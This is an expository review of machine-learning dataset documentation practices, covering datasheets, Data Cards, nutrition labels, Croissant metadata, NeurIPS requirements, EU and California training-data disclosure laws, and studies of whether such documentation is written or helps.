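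The proposal fits found data less well. The makers of C4 could not have kept a diary of how its web pages were created, but they could have written requirements for the filters. They could have required, say, that at most 10% of the removed pages mentioning "gay" be inoffensive. That would have been easy to test on a sample, and judging by the audit by Dodge and colleagues, C4 would have failed. The documents can cover how found data was selected but not how it was created, and questions about consent mostly concern its creation.

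### A pedestrian-braking project in Sweden

No team seems to have published a trial in which it wrote all five documents and measured the effort and the benefit. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes the closest case, a Swedish research project that developed SMIRK, a program that brakes a simulated car when a pedestrian is about to step in front of it. The developers followed a different method, AMLAS, for collecting evidence that a machine learning system is safe, and they published the code, the data and the safety documents.

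AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence, several of which resemble the documents that Hutchinson and colleagues propose. The SMIRK team wrote 20 requirements for its data. One requires the box around a pedestrian to contain the whole person, and another allows it to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest such box. A table links the data requirements to 10 of the 12 requirements for the detector, so readers can see why each data requirement is there. The team also logged how it generated images of 4,928 scenes with pedestrians. Automatic tests check new images, for example by comparing their colours with those of existing images to catch night scenes that don't belong.

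The records also let people dispute the team's choices. The team roughly matched its simulated pedestrians to those killed on Swedish roads, then raised the share of women to reduce a possible bias. Children make up 12.5% of the dataset, close to their share of deaths, although people under 20 are 23% of the population. One could reasonably argue for more children, but few users would know to do so without the record.

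Formal reviews also led the team to add two requirements, that the detector must work for pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. The reviewers had read the system requirements separately before meeting to compare notes.

However, a written requirement doesn't guarantee a sound test. SMIRK's specification requires that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one image. The table of test results allows 3% of sequences to do worse, rather than 1%. With its filter for unfamiliar objects switched on, the system did worse in 2.3% of sequences in the independent test, which the testers recorded as a pass even though it failed the written requirement. Either limit may be the mistaken one, but the testers concluded that the system had met every requirement. Publishing both documents lets outsiders find such a discrepancy, but only if they compare the two.

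Liability was the project's worst problem. Its industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names anywhere that might imply legal responsibility. To keep going, the team removed most of the information about which partner had done what and added a warning against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Hutchinson and colleagues rely on named owners, which this project mostly had to give up even though its system was only a simulation.

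SMIRK is an easy case in other ways. The simulator provides each pedestrian's exact position, so there were no labellers to disagree, and the images showed no real people whose consent was needed. The setting was a country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian. Even so, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes the amount of safety documentation as considerable, and a city bus company would need much more.

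### Later frameworks

Several newer proposals keep the idea of documented stages and add something missing from Hutchinson and colleagues' work. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, all at the chip company Qualcomm, start from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. They link each safety goal to a measurable property of the dataset and to the evidence that the dataset has it. They also describe a faster development cycle in which a system in use flags its own likely mistakes, people relabel those examples, and the company retrains the model. A team that does this every week can't hold a full review each time, so it would have to check more of its requirements with automatic tests.

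Legal frameworks could supply some of the consequences that templates lack, because a regulator can penalise a company for missing records. *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development* (Khan and Hanna, 2022) brought dataset accountability into legal scholarship, which had paid it less attention than computer science had. Hanna also co-wrote the original proposal. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the records that the European Union's AI Act requires, with separate ones for data, models and applications. Under its approach, someone who alters a dataset can either work with its owner on a new version or publish a separate dataset whose documents refer to the original.

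*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives outside assessors a scoring guide. One item covers whether a team has decided who will store, maintain, update and eventually retire its dataset. Another covers whether a working system exists for these tasks, so a team can't get full marks for a plan it hasn't carried out.

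## Documents that accompany a released dataset

The five documents that Hutchinson and colleagues propose are mainly for the people who build a dataset and those who check their work. Someone who finds the finished dataset online mostly wants to know whether it suits their purpose. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several formats for such readers, ranging from long questionnaires to files that software can read.

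### Datasheets and data statements

Manufacturers of electronic components supply each part with a datasheet that lists its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) argue that every dataset should have one too. They circulated a first draft in March 2018.

"Datasheets for Datasets" proposes a template of about fifty questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions cover, for instance, who paid for the dataset, how much the labellers earned, what errors the data contain and whom to contact. Makers should read all the questions before they collect anything, while they can still ask people for consent, and then answer each group as they reach that stage.

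Gebru and colleagues tried their datasheet questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. After talking to outside lawyers, the researchers also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. A dataset's makers can therefore record in the datasheet that nobody gave consent, and they do not have to decide whether that was legal.

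A general template can miss what matters most in a particular field. In 2018, Emily M. Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a document designed for language datasets. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a prose summary of the populations a dataset represents. Bender and Friedman wanted data statements to become standard in research papers and in the documentation of language systems, so that readers could see how well the people who produced the data matched the people a system would serve. Dodge and colleagues ran into a mismatch of this kind when they used a dialect model trained on tweets to classify web pages.

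Gebru and colleagues credit Bender and Friedman with pointing out that labellers' native language or social background may also be worth recording. The general datasheet includes questions about who collected the data and how much they earned, but not about their native language, which could matter a good deal if they were labelling comments as rude.

### The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild

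Gebru and colleagues wrote a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 collection of news photographs on which companies later advertised their scores. They had not made the dataset themselves, and compiled the datasheet from its website and several papers about a decade after its release. They chose this dataset partly because its makers had documented it so well. Three of the datasheet's answers would have been particularly useful to later users.

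One question is whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations. The makers had no such figures at release, but in a 2014 study three crowdworkers labelled each photograph. According to these labels, 77.5% of the people were male, 83.5% were White, 8.47% were Black and 1.57% were 20 or younger. A buyer of face recognition software could have learned from these figures that a score on the dataset mostly reflects performance on White adults. If 8.47% of the test pairs showed Black people, a program that made mistakes on 10% of those pairs and on none of the others would still score above 99%.

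Another question is whether the people consented to the collection and use of their data. According to the datasheet, they did not, because their photographs were already public in the news, and they had no way to withdraw. A developer whose employer required consent would have known to look for another dataset.

The datasheet also includes a question about which tasks the dataset should not be used for, and the answer is high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement. A police force could have learned from this not to choose a product by its score on the dataset. But the answer gives no reason, and it fits poorly with the previous answer, which rates the risk of harm as "minimal" because the data were already public, even though a product that works badly can cause harm whether or not the data were public.

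The sample datasheet has other weaknesses. It gives the number of people as 5,749 in one place and 5,649 in another. Its answer on whether the people were notified is "Unknown", but it states elsewhere that nobody explicitly informed them. Gebru and colleagues don't present datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains, and a reader who relies on a figure should still check it. An honest "Unknown" is still useful, as in the answer about ethical review, because readers then know not to assume that a review took place.

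### Nutrition labels and Data Cards

Fifty written answers for each dataset are a lot to read for someone comparing ten. Holland and colleagues therefore modelled their Dataset Nutrition Label on the nutrition panel that US law requires on packaged food. Anyone with access to the data can make a label, and its main readers are data specialists who are choosing a dataset or about to train a model on one.

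The Dataset Nutrition Label has seven modules. Only the first is compulsory, and it covers basic facts such as the dataset's licence, file format and share of missing values. People write the modules on provenance and the meaning of each column. Software can produce the rest, which include summary statistics, correlations between columns and a comparison with outside data such as a census.

Holland and colleagues tested the Dataset Nutrition Label on a database of payments from drug and device companies to American doctors and teaching hospitals. They compared the payments with 2010 census data and found that payments were slightly higher in areas with more White residents and slightly lower in rural areas. A datasheet could easily omit such a pattern, because the dataset's makers might never have looked for it. But the prototype handled only tables, and the comparison depends on the quality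 of the census data.

The comparison with food is also imperfect, because a food label can give amounts as a percentage of a recommended daily intake, but nobody can recommend a share of missing values that suits every purpose. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports, from user feedback, that one fixed label could not be relevant to everybody, and that people usually had a use in mind and wanted to know about problems with that use.

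In the second version of the label, the reader picks an intended use and sees the warnings that apply to it, with a colour showing whether there is a known remedy. One of the first datasets the project chose was a collection of melanoma photographs. If it contained few pictures of dark skin, a developer of a diagnostic tool would need a warning, but someone testing image compression probably would not. Somebody has to think of each use and write its warnings, and Chmielinski and colleagues accept that a label may omit harms from uses it doesn't list.

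Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) designed the Data Card, a dataset summary for readers with very different levels of expertise, including reviewers who may never open the data. They developed the format at Google over two years, working with 12 teams on 22 cards. The template covers 31 themes and breaks each one into questions at three levels of detail, called telescopes, periscopes and microscopes.

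| Level | Example question about sensitive personal attributes |
|---|---|
| Telescope | Does the dataset contain any? |
| Periscope | Did the makers collect each one on purpose, or can somebody infer it from the data? |
| Microscope | Why did they include it, and how might that affect use of the dataset? |

Telescope questions were the easiest to answer, but the answers weren't very useful. Microscope questions were the hardest because dataset makers had to write down their reasons for the first time, but those answers helped people assess risks and improve datasets. A form with only tick boxes would probably get more answers but be less useful.

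One of the cards described 30,000 images in which labellers had recorded people's apparent age. According to the card, nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable, and their questions led to a discussion of when labellers should use that answer. The team had started the card only after finishing the dataset. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend writing the card while creating the dataset, which would have let the team discuss the question during labelling.

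### Croissant

Datasheets, data statements and Data Cards are mostly prose, which ordinary software can't reliably search or compare. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024), in *Croissant*, describe a format that addresses this. A Croissant file is a text file, separate from the data, in which every fact has a named field. It has four layers:

1. General facts, such as the dataset's name, licence and makers.
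2. The files that make up the dataset and where to download them.
3. The way those files combine into records, for instance by matching each photograph to a row in a table.
4. The role of each part in machine learning, such as which column holds the target label and which records are test data.

With this information, a program can load a dataset that the program's developer has never seen. If a user wants only the validation data from COCO, a collection of photographs, the program can identify which of three archives to download. Google's dataset search engine also lets people search only for datasets that have a Croissant file, wherever they are hosted.

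MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the Croissant format, published the current version, 1.1, on 29 January 2026. Its main additions are fields for provenance and conditions of use. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) used this version in *CroissantMiner*, a benchmark for software that fills in Croissant fields from dataset papers. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) also defines a Responsible AI extension, which has 20 fields on matters such as collection, labelling, biases and limitations. Nearly all of these fields hold free text.

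Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate Croissant files automatically, according to the hosting guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main programming libraries, can load datasets described in Croissant. MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata and lists Common Crawl among the adopters. The four hosting sites fill in only the core fields, and dataset makers have to complete the fields on bias themselves, so the count shows that the format is widely used but doesn't measure how many makers have described their dataset's biases. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the conference would require a minimum set of these fields.

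| Format | Who writes it | When | Main readers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The dataset's makers | Throughout development | People deciding whether to use the dataset | About fifty questions, from funding to upkeep |
| Data statement | People publishing language research or systems | With the paper or system | Developers and researchers working on language | The populations behind the data |
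| Dataset Nutrition Label | Anyone with access to the data | Once the data exist | Data specialists | Basic facts and statistics, and in later versions warnings for a chosen use |
| Data Card | The dataset's team | Ideally alongside the dataset | Developers and reviewers with varied expertise | 31 themes at three levels of detail |
| Croissant | Hosting sites for the core fields, makers for the rest | At publication | Software, and people using it to find and load data | Files, structure, licence and sources, with optional fields on biases and limitations |

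### The face dataset as Croissant fields

Part of a Croissant file for Labeled Faces in the Wild might look like this:

```
"name": "Labeled Faces in the Wild",
"rai:dataCollection": "Photographs from online news
    articles. The people in them did not give consent.",
"rai:dataBiases": "77.5% of the people are male, 83.5% are
    White and 1.57% are 20 or younger (2014 estimate).",
"rai:dataLimitations": "Not for high-stakes tasks such as
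    law enforcement.",
"prov:wasDerivedFrom": {"@id": "urn:dataset:FacesInTheWild"}
```

All three answers fit in the extension, but they are less prominent there than in a datasheet. A datasheet includes a direct question about consent, so a missing answer is visible. None of the extension's 20 fields is specifically for consent, so makers have to put this information in a general description of how they collected the data, where nobody would notice if it were missing. Version 1.1 can label data with the uses that participants have permitted, such as non-commercial research, but this doesn't help if nobody asked the participants.

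The percentages also appear inside a sentence, so a program could not easily search for face datasets in which at least 40% of the people are women. The extension's specification mentions a field for the demographics of the people in a dataset, but leaves it out of the list of defined fields. Version 1.1 lets makers attach statistics as separate values, but a search would still work only if most makers used the same categories.

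Croissant also requires a licence, and this dataset has none. The datasheet can include an explanation that the newspapers own the copyright and the makers ask only for a citation. The Croissant licence field needs a document or link, so someone filling it in may be tempted to pick a standard licence that nobody granted.

The last line of the example gives a machine-readable link to Faces in the Wild, the earlier collection from which the makers took their photographs. If everyone who altered the dataset had included a similar link, Peng and colleagues could have found many of its 20 derivatives with a search instead of reading hundreds of papers. A Croissant file can also hold a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Researchers who used a "cleaned" version of MS-Celeb-1M could have given its checksum to show which version they used.

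MLCommons calls Croissant 1.1 an "active enforcer" of rules on data use because a program can check whether a proposed use is permitted. This works only if people use software that makes the check, respect the result, and have metadata with the correct fields. In MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), one example is described as permitting general research, which is code 42 in a vocabulary borrowed from genetics. The sample metadata below the description instead gives code 6, which covers only health and medical research. A person reading both would probably notice the mistake, but a program would apply the narrower rule.

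People don't always agree on what a field means. Arda and colleagues had a language model fill in Croissant fields for 102 dataset papers, and 22 people judged the results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the judges' agreement was 0.96 on whether a dataset is continually updated, but only 0.45 on how makers had turned labellers' raw answers into final labels. It was −0.09 on "publisher", because some judges took the word to mean the hosting site and others the conference or the makers' institution.

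### Fixed questions and answers that fit the dataset

If all dataset makers answer the same questions, readers can compare datasets and see what information is missing. But many of the questions won't apply to a particular dataset, and they may not cover the most important fact about it. Gebru and colleagues let makers change or omit questions, and expect different fields to develop their own versions of the list.

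Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams at Google often copied a finished Data Card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template. The copies contained identical but wrong answers and repeated any errors in the original card. If a team had deleted a question as irrelevant, the next team never saw it. Documents can therefore inherit faults much as datasets do. Teams also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure, so readers couldn't tell whether a question didn't apply or nobody could answer it.

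The best compromise may be to set standard questions and let dataset makers answer in their own words, with guidance on what a good answer contains. NeurIPS does this in its online form, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*. It tells makers to describe the actual distribution, for instance that most labellers were university-educated people from the United States, Britain and Canada, rather than write that a dataset "may contain demographic bias". A few questions, such as those on consent, licence, known errors and source datasets, are probably worth asking about every dataset, even if the answer is "unknown".

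Software can write some of this documentation. *Croissant Baker*, a tool described in a 2026 paper of that name, generates Croissant files for datasets that their owners can't upload to a public site, such as medical records. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that use language models to fill in the fields from a dataset's paper. The systems did worst on long answers that draw on several parts of the paper, and such systems can find only what the dataset's makers wrote down.

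Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want dataset creators to reconsider their choices while answering the questions. This is a good reason to write the answers about purpose, consent and risks by hand, but a much weaker one for file sizes and column names, which a program is likely to record more accurately.

### Uses that come later

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that dataset makers can't anticipate every use. A datasheet written for Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007 would have lacked the demographic figures, which date from 2014, and any mention of the later version with added face masks.

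A datasheet could have helped people who used the dataset in ways nobody had planned for. According to the sample datasheet, the program used to find faces in the news photographs mostly missed those seen from the side, from above or from below. A company that wanted to recognise people from ceiling cameras could have concluded that a high score on this dataset was weak evidence that its product would work.

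The NeurIPS form has makers list tasks for which they have not shown the dataset to be valid, even if these seem like natural extensions of its purpose. Such a list is useful for the two or three most likely misuses. Makers could keep adding tasks indefinitely, so beyond those few it is more practical to state which uses they have tested and under what conditions.

Makers can also update the document. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet whenever the dataset changes, but a worrying new use can appear while the data stay the same. Croissant gives the description its own version number, so an owner can add a warning about such a use without releasing new data. Pushkarna and colleagues include a stage called "experience" in their framework, where a card records how the dataset has performed in use and what went wrong.

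Somebody has to collect that information, perhaps for decades. The other sample datasheet by Gebru and colleagues describes film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University labelled as positive or negative. Pang and Lee kept a public list of papers that had used the reviews, which most dataset makers don't do, but they stopped updating it in April 2012.

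## Whether documentation gets written and whether it helps

Researchers have measured how much of a dataset's documentation is missing more often than they have studied how people use the documentation that exists.

### What dataset papers leave out

Arda and colleagues made one of the largest recent counts of what dataset papers document while building a test of software that fills in Croissant fields. The 602 papers they used contained information for 19.2 of the 30 fields on average, or 64%. A language model compiled all 602 records, and people checked only 102 of them. The checked records averaged 21.7 filled fields and the unchecked ones 18.7. The researchers chose the 102 papers by hand and took the rest from the most downloaded datasets on Hugging Face, so the two groups of datasets may also differ in how well their makers documented them.

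In the checked records, 11.9% of entries for the ten basic fields were empty, compared with 35.6% for the twenty responsible-AI fields, which cover matters such as collection, labelling and bias. Across all 602 papers, more than 90% discussed the dataset's uses and limitations, but fewer than a quarter described what data were missing or gave the dates of collection. Bandy and Vincent could not establish exactly when the books in BookCorpus were collected.

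The average could be too low or too high for datasets in general. Arda and colleagues looked only at papers, so they counted a fact as missing if it appeared only on a dataset's web page. But popular datasets are probably better documented than most, and they counted a field as documented even if the paper contained little about it.

*The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) also assessed the quality of documentation. Its main sample was 30 datasets from the NeurIPS conference, ten from each year between 2021 and 2023. Two reviewers scored each dataset's documentation on 18 points. The best dataset met the minimum standard on 86% of them and the worst on 39%.

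All 30 datasets met the criterion for explaining their purpose, but none met the two that required a measurement of the dataset's environmental footprint and a statement of how its makers' backgrounds had shaped it. People can reasonably disagree about whether every dataset needs these. A dataset that failed both could score at most 16 out of 18, or 89%, so the top dataset did very well on the rest.

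The minimum standard was also fairly easy to meet. One paper could pass on "reliability" by describing the source videos for its screen captures, even if nobody else could obtain the videos to check. Under a stricter standard, more than half of the reviews gave full marks on only one of the 18 points.

The same team had tried its scoring method on 25 other NeurIPS datasets. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues report in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* that six had no datasheet or similar document. Some makers of the other 19 had lost essential details by altering a standard form, and some answers in the documentation were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

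Medical datasets have similar gaps. *VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) scored four well-known collections of medical scans against 22 criteria from its own documentation standard, and the collections met between 20% and 39% of them. These totals are bound to be low, since one criterion requires a marker file that few datasets outside the new standard would have. More worryingly, three of the four collections had no record of who or what had made each label. One of the three took its labels from software that read radiologists' reports, so a user can't assume that a doctor labelled each scan.

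### Half a million datasets on Hugging Face

Most datasets never appear in a conference paper. Hugging Face hosted 570,802 datasets on 1 December 2025, and Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, retrieved metadata for 554,300 of them. The metadata included creation dates for all of these and data sizes for 91%, because the site records or calculates such facts itself. Coverage was lower for facts that uploaders mostly have to declare, such as language, region and task. Someone who uploads a Swahili dataset faces no penalty for leaving out the language tag, but people who filter the site for Swahili text will then miss it.

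Adding a tag is also much easier than explaining how people collected the data. On Hugging Face, that explanation belongs on a page called a dataset card. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 of these cards in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of the cards had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data had the least text. The site has grown so much since then that these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

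*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) found that the link with popularity persisted in 6,481 cards collected in August 2025, all for datasets with an associated paper. Cards for crowdsourced datasets also tended to be less complete, with a correlation of −0.38, even though their readers have particular reason to want to know what the labellers were told and paid.

If most people use well-documented datasets, the share of users affected by gaps in documentation is smaller than the share of datasets with gaps. The reason popular datasets tend to be better documented is less clear. Good dataset cards may attract users, users may press dataset makers for better cards, or well-funded groups may be better at both documentation and publicity.

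### What the NeurIPS rules have achieved

NeurIPS has been adding documentation rules since it opened its dataset track in 2021. In the first year, authors had to submit documentation and explain how they would license, host and maintain the dataset. Later rules covered file formats, metadata, long-term preservation and permanent identifiers.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found no sign that documentation improved over the first three years. The median dataset met the minimum standard on 78% of the 18 points in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. Eight of the ten datasets sampled from 2021 had a structured document such as a datasheet, compared with five of the ten from 2023. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the sample is poor evidence of a decline, but it makes a large improvement unlikely.

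The rules look better in a comparison with data journals, where scientists publish descriptions of their datasets. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) covers 232 NeurIPS papers from the same three years.

| Information in the paper | Data journals | NeurIPS dataset track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalise | 8% | 65% |
| Social concerns | 12% | 58% |
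| Context of the speech, for language datasets | 17% | 72% |

The NeurIPS rules probably explain part of the difference. But NeurIPS authors also write for people who train models and expect a discussion of bias and generalisation, while a biologist publishing measurements may not have model training in mind. Even at NeurIPS, about a third of the papers had nothing on how far the data generalise.

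*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* reports that the provenance of NeurIPS datasets is often unclear because their makers describe filtering ambiguously. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) argues that the conference's policies still mainly produce descriptions of datasets, which are a weak basis for judging their quality.

The responsible-AI requirement that Vanschoren and colleagues announced for 2026 addresses some of this. The NeurIPS guidelines list eight items: limitations, biases, personal or sensitive information, valid uses of the dataset, social impact, any synthetic data, source datasets, and the steps taken to collect, label and clean the data. Authors may refer readers to a section of the paper if an answer doesn't fit in the file. Reviewers check for the information, and the conference may reject a paper that lacks it.

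The conference already required the basic Croissant file in 2025, and *Croissant Baker* reports that a file could be retrieved for 426 of the 497 papers accepted that year (85.7%). The other 71 may not have needed one, because the track also accepts papers that don't introduce a dataset. Arda and colleagues cite post-acceptance surveys in which 16% of authors reported difficulties with submission, mostly with hosting the data and generating the Croissant file.

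These figures are encouraging for the basic fields but are a poor guide to the 2026 requirement, because authors have to write the responsible-AI answers themselves. The conference's validator can detect an invalid or incomplete file, but it can't verify a claim that a dataset contains no personal information.

### Laws on training data

The European Union and California now require companies to publish information about the data used to build their AI models. These laws cover all of a model's data, which may include hundreds of datasets, whereas a conference can examine one dataset at a time.

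| Rule | Who must publish | What they must publish | When it applies | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Authors who submit a dataset | A Croissant file with basic fields and eight responsible-AI items | At submission | Possible rejection |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose AI models | A "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content | From August 2025 for new models, and by August 2027 for older ones | By the EU's AI Office, from August 2026 |
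| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI for public use in California | "High-level" information in 12 categories | From January 2026 | None specified |

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for the EU summary and describes it as a "common minimal baseline". In the six-page template, a company first identifies itself, its model and the broad types of training data. It then describes its sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, users' data, synthetic data and anything else. Finally, it explains how it handled copyright holders' limits on data mining and how it removed illegal content. The summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, so the law calls for broad coverage more than technical detail.

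Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 for the required public summaries of the content used to train general-purpose AI models. They first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then searched more widely and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary.

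The researchers scored each document on up to 242 points. The Swiss summary did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's scored 33% and 25%. It answered the template's question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bria's summary scored 87% for transparency while disclosing relatively little, because Bria trained only on licensed data and the template requires few details about that. A high score therefore means that a company completed the form well, but an outsider may still be unable to reconstruct the training data, and the answers may not have been checked against it.

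The search took place more than six months before the AI Office could penalise anyone, so it shows how companies behaved when the duty applied but could not yet be enforced. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements. A company that had stopped releasing new models would also have had until 2027 to comply, although Blankvoort and colleagues note that many of the major providers had released updates since the template came out.

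California's law produced faster results from some of the same companies. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, a summary in a database of AI laws, developers must publish their documentation by 1 January 2026 and again with each later release. The documentation must cover the sources of the data, the types of content and any modifications. Systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence are exempt.

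According to a legal update on Mondaq, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published documents by the deadline, in varying detail. xAI sued to have the law declared unconstitutional. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 required categories, and Anthropic's as more structured.

The three companies complied with California's law, which has no specific penalty, in the same month that researchers could not find the summaries required of them by another law, whose penalties had not yet taken effect. One likely reason is that California's law is easier to satisfy. Crowell & Moring points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the law doesn't define "high-level". A company can publish a page or two and reasonably argue that it has complied, so it is hard to use the number of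 published documents to measure how much the public has learned.

### Documents drafted by language models

Rules like these increase the demand for documentation, and Hugging Face gained more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025. Several groups have therefore tried using language models to write the documentation.

The best system that Arda and colleagues tested, a single request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 that included the whole paper, scored 0.709 out of 1 for filling in Croissant fields from a paper. Systems that split the work among several steps did worse, cost more, and left 11% to 15% of the documented responsible-AI fields empty, compared with 2.4% for the single request. Newer models would probably do better but make similar kinds of mistakes.

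When people checked an earlier model's drafts for the 102 papers, 16.6% of their ratings identified a fault. Of these faults, 43% were incomplete answers, 19.5% were information in the wrong field, and 9.7% were invented facts. About 1.6% of all ratings therefore identified an invented fact, or roughly one in every two 30-field records. The true rate may be higher, because people checking a plausible draft can overlook mistakes they would not have made themselves.

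That rate is too high because some of the inventions are in fields where errors can do harm. An invented account of consent is much worse than a wrong publisher, and a reader cannot tell it from a real one. Omissions are safer because a reader can see that a field is empty and ask about it.

Some systems also try to fill the empty fields. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues built one that extracts what it can from a dataset's paper and web page, then fills the remaining fields by adapting the cards of similar datasets. This may work for a standard file format, but a borrowed answer about consent or pay would describe the people involved in a different dataset. Teams at Google made the same mistake by hand when they copied finished Data Cards, along with their wrong answers.

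Language models rated the system's data cards above those written by people. This is limited evidence that the system's cards are better, because human cards are often incomplete and a judge may prefer a plausible answer, even a wrong one, to a blank. Human judges ranked the system second among the methods tested.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write cards for datasets and AI models, using research papers as the source. Every model did worse on the dataset cards, probably because papers often treat a dataset as a side issue. The weakest sections were ethics and maintenance, where the models filled in fewer than half of the expected fields on average. The highest-scoring model was usually faithful to the paper but omitted about 30% of the fields in the reference cards for datasets. Its lead deserves some caution because language models wrote the reference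 cards and this model had selected the evidence for them.

A safer approach is to let software record only what it can read from the files. *Croissant Baker* takes column names, data types and file sizes from the data, and leaves descriptions and other judgements to a person or to an assistant whose work a person reviews. It produced valid files for 24 of 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025, and its data types matched those in the authors' submissions for 97.9% of the columns compared.

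### Whether a datasheet changes what people do

The most direct test of datasheets is an experiment by Karen Boyd, described in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and had them think aloud while using it for a task. The eleven who also received a datasheet consulted it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve.

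This is good evidence that a datasheet can draw attention to a problem. But the engineers knew that a researcher was listening, they had the document at hand, and no product launch depended on the result. An engineer at work may never open the datasheet, or may notice the problem and use the dataset anyway because there is no alternative. A sample of 23 is also too small to show which parts of a datasheet helped.

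Filling in a datasheet seems to prompt less reflection than its designers hoped. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*. The participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI, and they often found it hard to imagine what a stranger to their dataset would need to know. They wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools and to be automated as much as possible.

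According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, Heger's participants did see a practical benefit to documentation, observing that knowledge people carry in their heads may be lost unless somebody writes it down. That is a reason to document a dataset even if the form doesn't make anyone more ethical, since the dataset's makers may need the information after a colleague leaves.

The wish to automate documentation conflicts with the view of Gebru and colleagues that writing the answers makes people think. Heger's interviews weaken that view somewhat, because participants wrote the answers and still missed the point of many questions. But the interviews don't settle the matter, because the participants all worked at one company and answered the questions in a short interview exercise rather than while planning a dataset.

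Boyd's experiment is far from showing that datasheets reduce harm. The sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild includes figures on how few children and Black people the dataset contains. For those figures to help anyone, a developer has to read them, find better test photographs, improve the product where it fails, and sell a version that makes fewer mistakes about those people. Boyd tested something like the first step. An experiment could test more of them by giving the datasheet to a random half of a group of development teams, then comparing how often the two halves' finished systems make errors for different groups of people.

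Comparing well-documented datasets with poorly documented ones would not show whether documentation helps. Makers who document thoroughly are probably more careful in other ways too, so their datasets might cause less harm even if nobody read the documentation. Completion rates are also weak evidence. Muthu and Shalen acknowledge that their standard requires makers to document quality but does not ensure it, and that a bad dataset in their format would still be bad, though visibly so. Even that visibility can be limited, because a record with only a labeller's identifier and the name of a program meets their minimum for documenting who made a label.

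### Disclosure without power

Critics object that information is of little use to people who can't act on it. The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild may lead a developer to avoid photographs used without consent, but it doesn't help the people in them, who will probably never see it.

Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, who reported low pay and no compensation for exposure to graphic content. An accurate datasheet would disclose labellers' low pay but would not raise it. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* describes a broader objection from other research, that looking for bias in datasets distracts people from labour conditions and from the relationships between those who make and use the data.

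Disclosure can make it easier to avoid responsibility. According to a review cited by Bhardwaj and colleagues, researchers who wrote impact statements for 2021 NeurIPS papers typically left it to other practitioners to identify and prevent harm. Someone who has disclosed a risk may feel that the reader is now responsible for dealing with it.

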